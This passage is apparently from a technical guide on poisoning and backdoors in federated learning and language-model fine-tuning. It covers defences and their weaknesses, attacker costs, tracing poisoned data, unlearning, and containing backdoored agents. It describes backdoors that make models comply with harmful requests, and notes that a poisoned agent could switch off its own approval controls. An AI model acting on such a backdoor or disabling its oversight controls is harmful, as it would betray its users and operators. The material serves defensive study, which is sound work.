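| Server's time per additional client | 3 milliseconds | 15 milliseconds |

These are very small models. Proof time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so if the trend continued, each client would need about 15 minutes per round for a model with a million parameters. Ma and colleagues explicitly leave large language models out of scope. In their settings, they also assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious, that at most 5% drop out, and that the server follows the protocol.

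### Why a valid size is not enough

A client can train on poisoned data and still send an update of a permitted size. Ma and colleagues promise that malicious clients can affect the sum only by misreporting their updates within the allowed range. The backdoor in the flag example stayed within that range in every round, and so did the attack that Wen and colleagues designed.

Clients can prove more about an update than its size. In *ByzSFL*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have each client compute its own FLTrust weight, which measures how well its update agrees with one from the server's trusted data, and prove in zero knowledge that it did so correctly. They report that the method is about 100 times faster than existing ones. It still has FLTrust's weaknesses, so small repeated biases can defeat it.

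Choi and colleagues use secure multi-party computation instead of zero-knowledge proofs. Each client splits its update and a sample of its data into shares for several computers. For example, the number 5 might become 12, −9 and 2, which add up to 5. The computers work on the shares together, which lets them test one client's model on other clients' data without seeing either. They then discard the updates that perform worst and any that are too long. More than half of the computers must be honest.

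In tests on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients, a size limit alone gave 78–79% accuracy against three standard attacks, but only 21.8% against an attack tailored to defeat it. The new system kept 73.3% accuracy against an attack tailored to defeat it, even though the malicious clients could also falsify the test scores that depended on their data.

This protection is slow and transfers a lot of data. With 20 clients and a standard image network, ResNet-18, one round of tests took about 7 minutes over a simulated local network and 58 minutes over a simulated long-distance one, even though each client had supplied only ten test examples. The size check took another 6 to 14 minutes and transferred 9.6 GB. Choi and colleagues also evaluated only attacks meant to lower accuracy. A backdoor on rare inputs would probably pass the tests unless another client happened to supply one of those inputs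 as a test example.

Size limits can also exclude honest clients. In another experiment, some clients' data changed from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The server had based its limits on a fixed set of handwritten digits, and it rejected every update from these clients. Choi and colleagues' system, run without its size check, adapted because its test data changed along with the clients' data.

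Trusted hardware can also combine privacy with inspection. If the server's aggregation program runs in a protected part of the processor, it can decrypt every update and apply any robust rule, while the operator sees only the result. This avoids most of the overhead of cryptography, but a flaw in the chip could expose every client's update. Trusted hardware on clients' devices can confirm that the correct training program ran, but not that its examples were genuine.

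| Method | What it checks | Whom the clients and server must trust | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size proofs (Ma and colleagues) | The size of each update | The server to follow the protocol, and most of the committee | Any poison within the limit |
| Weight proofs (Fan and colleagues) | Agreement with the server's trusted data | Two servers not to collude | Small repeated biases |
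| Cross-client tests (Choi and colleagues) | Size, and accuracy on other clients' data | More than half of the computers | Backdoors whose inputs are missing from the test data |
| Trusted hardware on the server | Anything a robust rule can check | The chip's maker | Whatever the rule misses |
| Trusted hardware on clients | That the correct program ran | The maker of every client's chip | Poisoned data |

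Ma and colleagues argue that systems with several independent servers are rarely practical. A company that runs all of them has to keep them isolated from one another, and using outside servers adds engineering work and risk. A group of hospitals may find such a system easier to set up than a phone company would, because each hospital could run one of the servers.

### One attacker with many clients

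All the guarantees above depend on the share or number of malicious clients, but a server counts accounts, and one person can create many. If a system has 100 honest clients and fails when a quarter of all clients are malicious, an attacker can break it by adding 34 fake ones. In the voting scheme with 20 groups, 34 fake clients assigned at random would reach about 16 of the groups.

Farhadkhani and colleagues stress how easily people create fake accounts on web platforms, and cite a report that Facebook removed about 6 billion in 2019. They argue that, for safety, models should learn only from data digitally signed by a known source. A signature links the data to a key, but one person can hold many keys unless somebody checks who registers them. The system of Ma and colleagues assumes that clients already have registered keys, so its protection depends on how carefully those keys were issued.

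Fake clients also weaken secure aggregation. If a dishonest server operator controls 99 of the 100 clients in a round, it can subtract their updates from the sum and read the remaining client's update.

Some rules from the previous section help against fake clients. FLTrust doesn't need an honest majority, and FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar, though an attacker can make them differ. Controlling registration is more direct. A group of hospitals can issue one key to each member under a contract, and an app that is open to the public can require a verified phone number or a key stored in the phone's hardware. Fake clients are still possible, but each one costs the attacker money, and the threat model should state how much.

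### Whether federated learning itself protects against poisoning

OWASP's entry on data and model poisoning recommends testing a model's robustness with red teams and adversarial techniques, and gives federated learning as an example of such a technique. This is misleading, because federated learning is a way of training a model, not testing one. OWASP may have meant adversarial training, which is training a model on deliberately altered inputs.

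Federated learning still offers some protection against poisoning. It has no central dataset that one insider could alter, and a server that limits the size of updates also limits each client's influence in a round. Ordinary central training doesn't limit the influence of a supplier's batch of examples in this way.

For a company that could collect the data itself, the disadvantages of federated learning outweigh the advantages. If it trains on customers' phones instead, every phone can send changes to the model, and the company can't remove duplicates, check labels or keep digests of the training examples. If it later discovers a backdoor trigger, it can't search the training data for examples that contain it. The company should choose federated learning when the data can't or shouldn't leave the phones, and accept that the model will be more exposed to poisoning.

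## Judging the risk in a real federated deployment

In most of the federated attacks described so far, the attacker controls between 5% and 40% of the clients. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could control that many in practice. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued in 2021 that deployed systems are robust even with simple defences. Others counter that backdoors need few clients, and that a group of hospitals has little in common with a network of phones.

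### What it costs to control enough phones

Google's phone keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million Android devices to control 25% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% of clients a realistic upper limit for attackers who only poison the data on devices, and 0.01% for those who break into devices to send false updates. They estimate that an attacker who bought phones would pay about $25 each. An attacker could instead rent a botnet or exploit a popular app, but would then have to evade malware scanners and keep up with frequent changes to the training software. Anyone with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords.

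At $25 each, 250 million phones would cost $6.25 billion, but an attacker who wants only 0.01% of a billion phones needs 100,000 devices, or $2.5 million. For an app with a million users, the same share is 100 devices, or $2,500. A limit that makes sense for Google's keyboard may therefore be far too low for a smaller app.

### Accuracy under untargeted attacks

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only untargeted poisoning, partly because an operator may never notice it. A company whose model reaches 80% accuracy, for example, has no way of knowing that it could have reached 85%. The table shows their main results for plain averaging on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

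| Dataset | Clients | No attack | 0.1% of clients train on poisoned data | 0.01% of clients send false updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The last column needs to be read with caution. The paper's introduction gives the ten-point loss on FEMNIST, but a later section puts it at about two points. For CIFAR-10 and Purchase, 0.01% of the clients is less than one client, so those figures can't describe a fixed group of attackers.

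The scoring method matters more, because Shejwalkar and colleagues scored each attack by the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its update by an enormous number, and they acknowledge that the model learns nothing more once the server draws one such client. The accuracy figures therefore mostly show how far training got before that happened. In the FEMNIST test, the server drew 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. With three attackers among 34,000 clients, the chance of drawing at least one during training was about 89%, so the final model would usually have been useless.

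The results for robust rules are more convincing, because those rules prevent a single update from ruining the model. With norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, attacks by 1% of clients reduce accuracy by less than one point in most settings. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending false updates, accuracy did not fall with Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, and it fell by less than five points with norm bounding.

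Limiting how much data each client may contribute also helps. When up to 1% of clients were compromised, attackers who trained on 1,000 times as much poisoned data as the average client holds did negligible damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with plain averaging.

### Backdoors need fewer clients

The same paper cites evidence that deployed systems may be vulnerable to backdoors, which these results don't rule out. Bhagoji and colleagues showed that a single attacker could make a model misclassify one chosen input every time under plain averaging. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a next-word prediction model, and it worked more than 90% of the time. Shejwalkar and colleagues also note that changing labels alone can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, although this has no effect as an untargeted attack.

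The 2021 results are good evidence that norm bounding protects a large phone network's general accuracy. They provide almost no evidence about whether it stops backdoors, because honest clients may have no data that would correct one, as the previous section explained.

### How often the server draws an attacker

Many backdoor studies place a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that real servers draw clients at random. In their example, a server draws 10 of 100 clients in each round. They calculate that an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four clients into a round.

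If the attacker controls m clients, the probability that the server draws exactly k of them is

C(m, k) × C(100 − m, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. By this formula 69 clients are enough, with a probability of 99.1%, while 68 give 98.9%. The figure of 71 is correct only if the server can draw the same client twice in one round. The correction makes no difference to the argument, but the target of four clients does. The table shows the chances for smaller numbers of attackers.

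| Compromised clients out of 100 | Average number in a round | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with at least four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 0.8% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 95% | 21% |
| 69 | 6.9 | over 99.99% | 99.1% |

An attacker who controls ten clients will almost never have four of them in the same round, but will have at least one in two rounds out of three. Chen, Zhao and colleagues also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, which is correct for one particular client (0.1⁵). With ten compromised clients, the chance that at least one takes part in each of five given rounds is about 13%, and the first run of five such rounds would come after about 20 rounds on average.

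Random drawing doesn't reduce the attacker's average share either. Ten compromised clients still supply a tenth of all updates over time, but less regularly. This irregularity can help the defender, because some backdoors fade between the attacker's appearances, but it can also produce rounds with too many attackers for the defence to handle. With 25 compromised clients, a trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values would cope with the average round, but about a fifth of rounds would include four or more attackers.

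### Backdoors under more realistic conditions

Chen, Zhao and colleagues tested backdoors on six datasets: CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, film reviews, news articles, and tables of hospital stays and purchases. Between 1% and 10% of the 100 clients were compromised. The clients had uneven data, devices of different speeds and unreliable connections. The attackers could share information with each other but could not enlarge their own updates. They also could not see honest clients' updates, partly because waiting for the slowest honest client could make them miss the round's deadline. The server used plain averaging with no defence.

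In idealised runs, with evenly distributed data and reliable devices, several attacks worked almost every time on many of the datasets. Under realistic conditions, success depended heavily on the dataset. On the hospital records, an edge-case backdoor stayed effective, but the other three attacks tested there did much worse. On the purchase records, an attack that splits its trigger among several clients succeeded at one level of poisoning, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that level, so an operator would have noticed. Controlling more clients did not always make an attack stronger, and success rates often fluctuated late in training.

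However, several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets. The strongest attacks on text also reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly, which is the most worrying result for anyone training a keyboard or chatbot model.

The researchers changed the data, the devices and the connections together, so the experiment doesn't show which condition weakened the other attacks. One of the weak attacks, model replacement, normally works by enlarging the attacker's update, which the test prohibited. The researchers justify the ban by saying that enlarged updates visibly harm accuracy. But plain averaging doesn't stop a real attacker from sending one, so an operator shouldn't count that attack's failure as protection. The paper also leaves out its results for untargeted attacks, so it doesn't directly test the conclusions of Shejwalkar and colleagues.

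### What federated platforms offer

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also surveyed 14 software platforms for federated learning, nine from industry and five from universities. All 14 offer plain averaging, and 11 list no defence against poisoning. Of the other three, IBM's platform includes Krum, while Alibaba's platform and Flower, a research framework, include both Krum and Bulyan. The researchers suggest that the newer defences' complexity and the computation they require deter operators from using them.

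The survey covers the features the software offers, which may differ from those operators switch on. It may also understate the protection available, because twelve of the platforms support differential privacy, which in federated learning usually involves limiting the size of each client's update. An operator who switches it on for privacy would then also get a form of norm bounding.

### Hospitals and banks

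Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider federations of up to 100 organisations safe. They simulated 50 organisations that each collect data from many people, a few of whom supply poisoned data. The poisoned data did not affect accuracy even with plain averaging, whether the poisoners were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations. They did not test false updates sent by an organisation itself. They argue that such an attack is impractical because banks and hospitals have contracts with each other and professionally maintained software. An attacker would have to break in and keep access for a long time, or persuade a member to risk prosecution.

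This is a reasonable argument that such attacks are unlikely, but not that they would do little damage. In a group of five hospitals, every member takes part in every round, so one compromised hospital always supplies 20% of the updates. That is 2,000 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for false updates from phones. A single insider with access to one hospital's training server could carry out the attack.

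The benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues is closer to this situation, because all its clients took part in every round. Its simplest backdoor attack, which adds a trigger to some images and changes their labels, was the most successful. It worked 73% of the time on MNIST and 74% on CIFAR-10, averaged over the defences and settings tested. More elaborate attacks often did worse because they needed careful tuning for each dataset.

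Errors could also be more serious than on a keyboard. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital system that predicts patients' need for oxygen from vital signs, laboratory reports and chest X-rays, and a credit-scoring system at the Chinese bank WeBank. A small federation should therefore test what happens if one whole member is hostile, even if it considers this unlikely.

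### Fine-tuning a language model together

Organisations can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on documents they can't share. According to *ProtegoFed* (2026), the clients usually leave the original model unchanged and train a small set of added matrices, called a LoRA adapter. Only the adapter passes between clients and server, but its size still causes problems for defences. In one experiment, an adapter for a version of Llama 2 with about 7 billion parameters had 16.8 million numbers, about 0.25% of the model. If the time needed for the zero-knowledge size proofs described in the previous section kept growing in proportion to the size of the update, each client would need more than four hours per round to prove that its update was within the limit.

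That experiment comes from Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*. They fine-tuned three models with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. In one test, the backdoor made the model respond negatively when the trigger appeared. The table gives the average success rate over five ways of planting the backdoor. The FreqFed defence looks for unusual frequency patterns in the updates.

| Rule | Llama 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Mistral |
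|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 68% | 34% | 24% |
| FLAME | 74% | 32% | 17% |
| FreqFed | 72% | 33% | 24% |
| FedGraph | 0% | 0.4% | 1.5% |

FLAME, one of the best defences in tests on small images, hardly helped. FedGraph, the researchers' own method, links clients whose updates point in similar directions and excludes those with an unusual pattern of links. It relies on malicious clients' updates being more alike than honest clients' updates, and the published attacks in this test were not designed to hide that similarity. FedGraph was also less reliable in other tests, where backdoors that made Llama 2 comply with harmful requests had success rates of up to 21%. Under plain averaging, those attacks weakened the model's safety training whether or not the trigger was present, so an ordinary safety test would have detected them.

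A federated model can also be poisoned when no client is malicious. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied ten honest clients that had unknowingly collected poisoned examples, for instance from a public dataset of chatbot conversations. When 2% of the examples on every client were poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time. When 10% of the data on affected clients was poisoned, it worked less than 1% of the time with one affected client and more than 60% of the time with four.

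In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Krum and FreqFed kept the attack's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. Beyond that point both failed, because the poisoned updates had become the normal ones. These results are more favourable than the paper's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective here. FreqFed failed against a malicious minority in the other experiment, possibly because the attackers enlarged their updates or because the data was less even.

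If all the members of a federation download the same public dataset, no aggregation rule based on a majority will protect them from any poison in it. They have to screen the data before training, and should compare provenance records to identify the sources they share. *ProtegoFed* proposes a defence that cleans the clients' data, and notes that a single client may have too little information to recognise the poison.

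These experiments used ten clients, which is more like a group of companies than a network of phones. They don't show how many phones an attacker would need to control to plant a backdoor in a language model if the server selects a few thousand from millions.

### A test protocol

An operator can answer some of these questions for its own system by simulating attacks before launch. The imaginary company that trains on customers' phones could do this as follows.

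1. **Set the number of attackers from a budget.** The company estimates what one compromised phone costs and what an attacker might spend. It then simulates the real number of clients per round and draws them at random. Only the drawn clients need to train, so the simulation doesn't have to run a million phones. A federation of hospitals would instead make one whole member hostile, then two.

2. **Use realistic data and devices.** Raj and colleagues found that most studies test a single kind of uneven data, usually images with some categories missing from each client. The company should use its own type of data and vary both the mix and the amount that clients hold. Slow phones should sometimes miss the deadline.

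3. **Give the attackers the defence.** They should know the aggregation rule and its settings, and adapt their updates to it. The tests should include untargeted attacks, a common trigger, a trigger based on rare inputs, and poison spread over honest clients.

4. **Run controls.** The company trains without an attack, with plain averaging and with its chosen rule, and repeats each run with several random seeds.

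5. **Measure the last tenth of training.** For 500 rounds, this means the average attack success rate over the last 50 and its standard deviation, as Chen, Zhao and colleagues recommend.

6. **Report ordinary accuracy for the same rounds.** An attack that ruins the model is a different problem from one that nobody would notice.

7. **Report the worst-served clients.** The company should give the accuracy for the worst tenth of clients as well as the average.

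Step 5 guards against both the best-round scoring described above and the common practice of reporting only the final round. Suppose an attack's success rate alternates between 95% and 15%. The final round could give either figure, while the last 50 rounds give an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 40 points. The company will release only one model, and half of the candidates have a backdoor that works 95% of the time, so this instability still leaves the company at risk, although Chen, Zhao and colleagues treat it as a weakness of the attack. The company should therefore also report how many of the last 50 models exceed a limit it set in advance.

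The protocol assumes that the server is honest. The survey *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that a compromised server can change clients' weights, send different models to different clients or help malicious clients plant a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that an insider who could compromise a tenth or more of an app's clients would probably control the server too. The company has to address the threat of a compromised server with access controls and independent records, because simulating malicious clients will not reveal it.

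Step 7 matters because an average can hide serious harm to a few clients. If an attack lowers accuracy by 45 points for 50 of 1,000 clients, the average falls by only 2.25 points. Robust rules can do similar harm to clients with unusual data even when nobody is attacking, so the company also needs the same figure from the runs without an attack.

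## Responding when poison is suspected or found

A response usually begins with a single clue, such as a customer's report of a strange answer, a warning from a data supplier or a scanner alert. Any of these may be a false alarm, so the team should start with steps it can easily reverse. The table lists the steps in order.

| Step | What the team does | Records it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the evidence | Copies the deployed model, its checkpoints, the training data, the logs, and the inputs and outputs that raised the alarm | Digests from before the incident, held by someone outside the team |
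| 2. Restrict the model | Withdraws it, goes back to an older version, or cuts off its access to tools and private data | A list of where each model runs and what it can reach |
| 3. Find the source | Traces the behaviour to training examples, an altered file or a federated client | Sources, collection times and training order; stored updates for federated learning |
| 4. List the descendants | Finds every dataset and model derived from that source | Parent datasets and bills of materials, searchable by digest |
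| 5. Choose a repair | Rolls back, retrains, fine-tunes or unlearns | Checkpoints, code, settings and random seeds |
| 6. Verify it | Repeats the inputs that caused the behaviour, then the ordinary tests | The saved inputs and earlier test results |
| 7. Notify those affected | Tells customers, the supplier and other users of the data | Who received which model files |

The team should preserve evidence first, because restarting a service can erase its logs and an insider who planted the poison may try to delete the traces. But if an agent is already running harmful commands, the team should cut off its access at once.

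Before searching the training data, the team should compare the deployed files with their manifest. A mismatch means someone changed the model after training, so the data may be fine.

### Testing which data causes the behaviour

Tracing starts from an input that produces the bad behaviour. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, proposed a method that gradually eliminates innocent data:

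1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's parameters.
2. Remove one group's influence with a fast, approximate method and check whether the bad behaviour remains.
3. If it does, treat that group as innocent and drop it from the list of suspects.
4. Regroup the remaining examples and repeat until only the responsible ones are left.

In tests against six attacks on image and malware classifiers, Shan and colleagues' method achieved precision above 98.4% and recall of 96.8%. At those rates, an investigator looking for 1,000 poisoned examples would find about 968 and wrongly flag about 16 clean ones. However, Jia, Fang and colleagues found that the method performs worse on unbalanced training data (*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, 2025).

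A team with provenance records can test whole sources by retraining. If one of 16 suppliers is responsible, the team can train on data from half of them, check whether the suspect behaviour appears, and keep halving the set of possible suppliers. This takes four training runs, which is practical for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

*UTrace* (2024) proves that removing one source at a time can fail to identify the poisoned sources, even with exact retraining. Suppose that a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents and two sources each supply 300. Removing either source leaves the backdoor working, so the test implicates neither. Training on each source alone would expose both, but it would miss two sources that supply 150 poisoned documents each. Removing either of those would disable the backdoor, so a careful investigator uses both tests.

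### Tracing with influence estimates

Influence estimates become practical once the team has a bad output to explain, though they are of little use for routine screening. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to trace poisoned training data and then unlearn it. Computing gradients for all the training examples takes about as much compute as one training pass over the same data. That is little compute for a few thousand fine-tuning examples, but for pretraining it could take about as much as training the model again, so the team should first use its records to narrow the search.

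Accuracy varies widely between methods. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a test on 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of them poisoned so that a short trigger changed the sentiment of the answer. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were similar. A method based on the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision. But every poisoned example contained the same trigger, so an investigator who recognised it could have found them with a text search.

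*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses a harder test on an 8-billion-parameter model, in which some harmless examples also contain the trigger but have correct answers. A text search would flag these too. The paper also stresses that the result depends on how the investigator defines the behaviour. For instance, asking what made the wrong answer more likely may point to different examples than asking what made the right answer less likely.

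Another approach is to retrieve the training files that seem most relevant to the bad output, check them for poison, set aside the confirmed ones and repeat. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), a study of poisoned code-completion models, includes such a method in its comparisons. Retrieval that relies on shared words would miss poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, which shares no words with the output it causes.

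### Choosing a repair

| Repair | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | The poison entered at a known, late stage | There may be no clean checkpoint |
| Retrain without the bad data | The team can identify nearly all the poison | Expensive, and any poison left behind can restore the backdoor |
| Fine-tune on clean data | General damage, or a known behaviour that the team can train against | Hidden triggers often survive |
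| Machine unlearning | Retraining is too expensive and the team can test the result | May leave the poison in place or damage the model |

Rolling back to an earlier checkpoint takes the least work. If the bad examples entered only during fine-tuning, the base model is unaffected and the team has to repeat only the later stages. But if the poison was spread through the whole of pretraining, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, even early checkpoints were trained on some of it.

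Retraining is reliable only if the team finds the poison. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set, and retraining failed to remove the effects even when they knew 80% of the manipulated examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reports that retraining with partial knowledge removed only 41% of the poison's effect on average. Removing everything from a suspect source is therefore safer than removing only the identified examples.

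Removing data can trigger an attack. In *Hidden Poison*, the attacker plants poisoned examples together with others that cancel their effect, then asks the model's owner to delete the second group. The repaired model therefore needs to be tested for new faults as well as the original one.

Fine-tuning on clean data is a poor remedy for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. In the largest model that Hu and colleagues trained, the backdoor triggered by an ordinary string was about as effective after the last stage of clean post-training as after the first.

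### Why unlearning falls short

Machine unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, with less computation than full retraining. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods, giving each a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computing used for the original training. The models were GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews, and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

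No method matched retraining across all the attacks. When 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 images carried poison meant to cause general damage, accuracy fell to 69.6%. Retraining restored it to 89.2%, and continuing to train on the clean images restored it to 86.7%. But continued training usually failed against targeted poison, which is aimed at particular inputs. Reversing the training steps for the poisoned examples helped the image classifier against targeted poison but did not help GPT-2. It reduced the classifier to random guessing when the poison was meant to cause general damage.

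Most of the methods appeared to work under the usual test of unlearning, which checks whether an example can be identified as part of the training data. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a more sensitive test. They added known random noise to some training examples and found that the model still depended on that noise after unlearning.

They suggest two reasons. Poison moves the parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples, so undoing it takes more steps. It also moves them in directions that clean data barely affects. The flag's coefficient in the first section's example is an extreme case, because clean data doesn't affect it at all. Experiments with simple linear models supported both explanations, but these explanations may not fully account for what happens in large networks.

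Other work has found a narrower use for unlearning. The SSD method shrinks the weights that matter much more to the identified poison than to the rest of the data. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed a simple backdoor when only 10% of the poisoned examples were known, probably because all the poisoned examples relied on the same weights. In Schoepf and Foster's tests, SSD removed 83% of the poison's effect on average, and their improved version removed 94% while lowering accuracy by 1.4 percentage points.

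This is compatible with the results of Pawelczyk and colleagues, who also tested SSD. Their targeted image attack had no shared trigger, so the poison was less likely to depend on a few weights. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that success varies with the type and setting of the attack. One method preserved accuracy when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images, but not 5,000. Unlearning is therefore worth trying on a simple image backdoor, but there is little evidence that it would repair a large language model.

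### Repairing a federated model

A federated server can't delete poisoned examples that it never held, but it can exclude malicious clients and train again. To find them after deployment, Jia and colleagues have the server save models and client updates from selected rounds, then trace a misclassified input back to the clients responsible. Retraining puts a heavy load on the honest clients, so Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, proposed that the server estimate most of their updates:

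1. During the original training, save the shared model and every client's update in each round.
2. Once the malicious clients are known, remove them and start again from the initial model.
3. In most rounds, estimate each remaining client's update from its old one.
4. Ask for real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate is suspiciously large.

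The updates here are gradients. The estimate is

new gradient ≈ old gradient + H × (new parameters − old parameters),

where H describes how the gradient changes as the parameters change. Suppose a client's loss is (θ − 3)²/2, so that its gradient is θ − 3 and H is 1. If θ was 5 in the original run, the server stored a gradient of 2. If θ is now 4, the estimate is 2 + 1 × (4 − 5) = 1, which is exactly right. In a neural network H keeps changing, so the server has to approximate it, and errors build up between the real updates.

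With 2,000 rounds, this schedule requires about 222 updates from each client, a reduction of almost 89%. On MNIST with 40 of 100 clients malicious, Cao and colleagues measured a reduction of 88%. The repaired model had the same 7% error rate and 1% attack success rate as a retrained one. Reusing the old updates without correcting them produced a model little better than guessing.

Storing client updates can be a serious obstacle. Cao and colleagues estimate that a small image model would need about 100 terabytes if a million clients each took part in 100 rounds. With updates the size of the 16.8-million-number adapter in the previous section, the same clients and rounds would need about 6.7 petabytes. Ten organisations training that adapter over 100 rounds would need only about 67 gigabytes.

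The stored updates are also a privacy risk, because an attacker who breaks into the server after training can take the whole history. Secure aggregation would prevent this, but it hides the individual updates that FedRecover needs, so an operator who switches it on gives up this kind of repair. Half of the 14 platforms that Chen, Zhao and colleagues surveyed offer secure aggregation.

Later tests were less favourable. *Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) found FedRecover unstable and slower per round than retraining (15.1 seconds against 12.1 on CIFAR-10). The paper's own method, Crab, was clearly more accurate on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but reached only 46.6% on CIFAR-10 when half of the clients were malicious. The table shows MNIST results from *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned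 Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), whose method is FAUN. Six of the 20 clients were malicious.

| Repair | Accuracy after an untargeted attack | Time | Backdoor success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | – | 99.8% |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 406 s | 0.3% |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 790 s | 0.5% |
| Crab | 93.6% | 376 s | 0.8% |
| FAUN | 96.3% | 124 s | 0.5% |

These times are not an entirely fair measure of FedRecover, which is meant to save work for phones rather than for the server. But the loss of accuracy matters. FedRecover's formula assumes that each client's update is a single gradient, whereas clients in both later studies trained for five passes over their data in each round, which may explain the loss. Clients in real systems often train for several steps too.

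Crab and FAUN also need less storage. Crab keeps 70% of clients' updates from 60% of rounds, or 42% of the total, and restarts from the latest saved model that the malicious clients had barely affected. In a 40-round run, that model came from round 5 to 7 when few clients were malicious and round 2 or 3 when half were, so rolling back saved little training. FAUN keeps only each malicious client's last ten updates and uses them to work out a correction to the poisoned model. On CIFAR-10 it reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.5% for retraining. However, one sign in the published formula would repeat the malicious updates instead of cancelling them, so anyone who implements it should check this first. *FedUP* (2025) instead removes selected weights, after which the model needs a few more rounds of training.

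Repairing a poisoned model gives undetected attackers another opportunity. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning*, designed an attack in which the remaining malicious clients send updates that keep the new model close to the poisoned one. Their defence accepts an estimate of a client's update only if it is consistent with that client's earlier updates. They tested the defence only on MNIST, and their proof assumes that the server has already found every malicious client, so it doesn't cover the attack they designed.

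### Containing poison that nobody has found

All these repairs depend on knowing that something is wrong. For agents, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what a model can do than to rely on clean data. Whatever the trigger is, the agent still has to carry out the harmful action, and a separate program can stop it. They recommend four kinds of control:

- **Least privilege:** the agent can reach only the files, accounts and tools that its task requires.
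- **Sandboxing:** it runs in an isolated environment, so a harmful command does limited damage.
- **Approval:** it may run only commands on an approved list, or a person must confirm high-risk ones.
- **Screening:** a classifier checks each action before it runs.

In a sandbox that can connect only to approved addresses, a backdoored agent could still issue a command to download a file from any other address, but the download would fail. This protection works even if the backdoor's trigger is an ordinary folder name that nobody could reasonably ban from users' requests.

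Approval works only if the person sees the exact command instead of the agent's description of it, and if requests are rare enough to get proper attention. The agent also must not have permission to edit the controls, since a poisoned agent could switch them off.

Containment doesn't help when the harm is in the model's normal output. A model can quietly favour one company's products, or a coding agent can add a subtle security flaw to a file it is allowed to edit, without any special access. Hu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining poison can plant such flaws as durably as it can plant a fixed command. A company can compare a sample of answers with those of an unrelated model and have people review important code, but both checks can miss a small or rare bias.

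### A poisoned dataset behind three models

Suppose the imaginary company buys 20,000 labelled examples from a supplier. It fine-tunes a support assistant on all of them and trains a complaint classifier on 60,000 examples, 9,000 of them from the supplier's dataset. Later, it fine-tunes the assistant on other data to make a phone version.

Six months after the delivery, the supplier warns that one of its labellers planted a backdoor, but names only 48 of the 60 poisoned examples. If the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to their own backdoor held here, the backdoor in the assistant would have a success rate of about 86% with all 60 examples. Retraining without the 48 would leave 12 and lower the rate to about 17%.

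| Question | With dataset records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are affected? | The dataset's digest appears in the records of the assistant and the classifier; the phone version's record names the assistant as its parent | Engineers remember the assistant, but all 11 models trained since the delivery are suspect |
| Which examples should go? | All 1,600 from that labeller, including the 12 that nobody has found | The 48 named ones, or the whole dataset if the company can still separate it from the rest |
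| Where should retraining start? | From the last checkpoint before each model saw the data | From any model that certainly predates the delivery |
| Who needs a warning? | Customers who received files with the affected digests | Every customer |

With records, the company can disconnect the assistant and its phone version from customer accounts on the first day, and have people check the classifier's decisions. It then retrains the assistant from the base model on the remaining 18,400 examples, and retrains the classifier without that labeller's work. The phone version can be rebuilt only after the assistant is repaired. A search for the dataset alone would have missed the phone version, because it never used the dataset directly.

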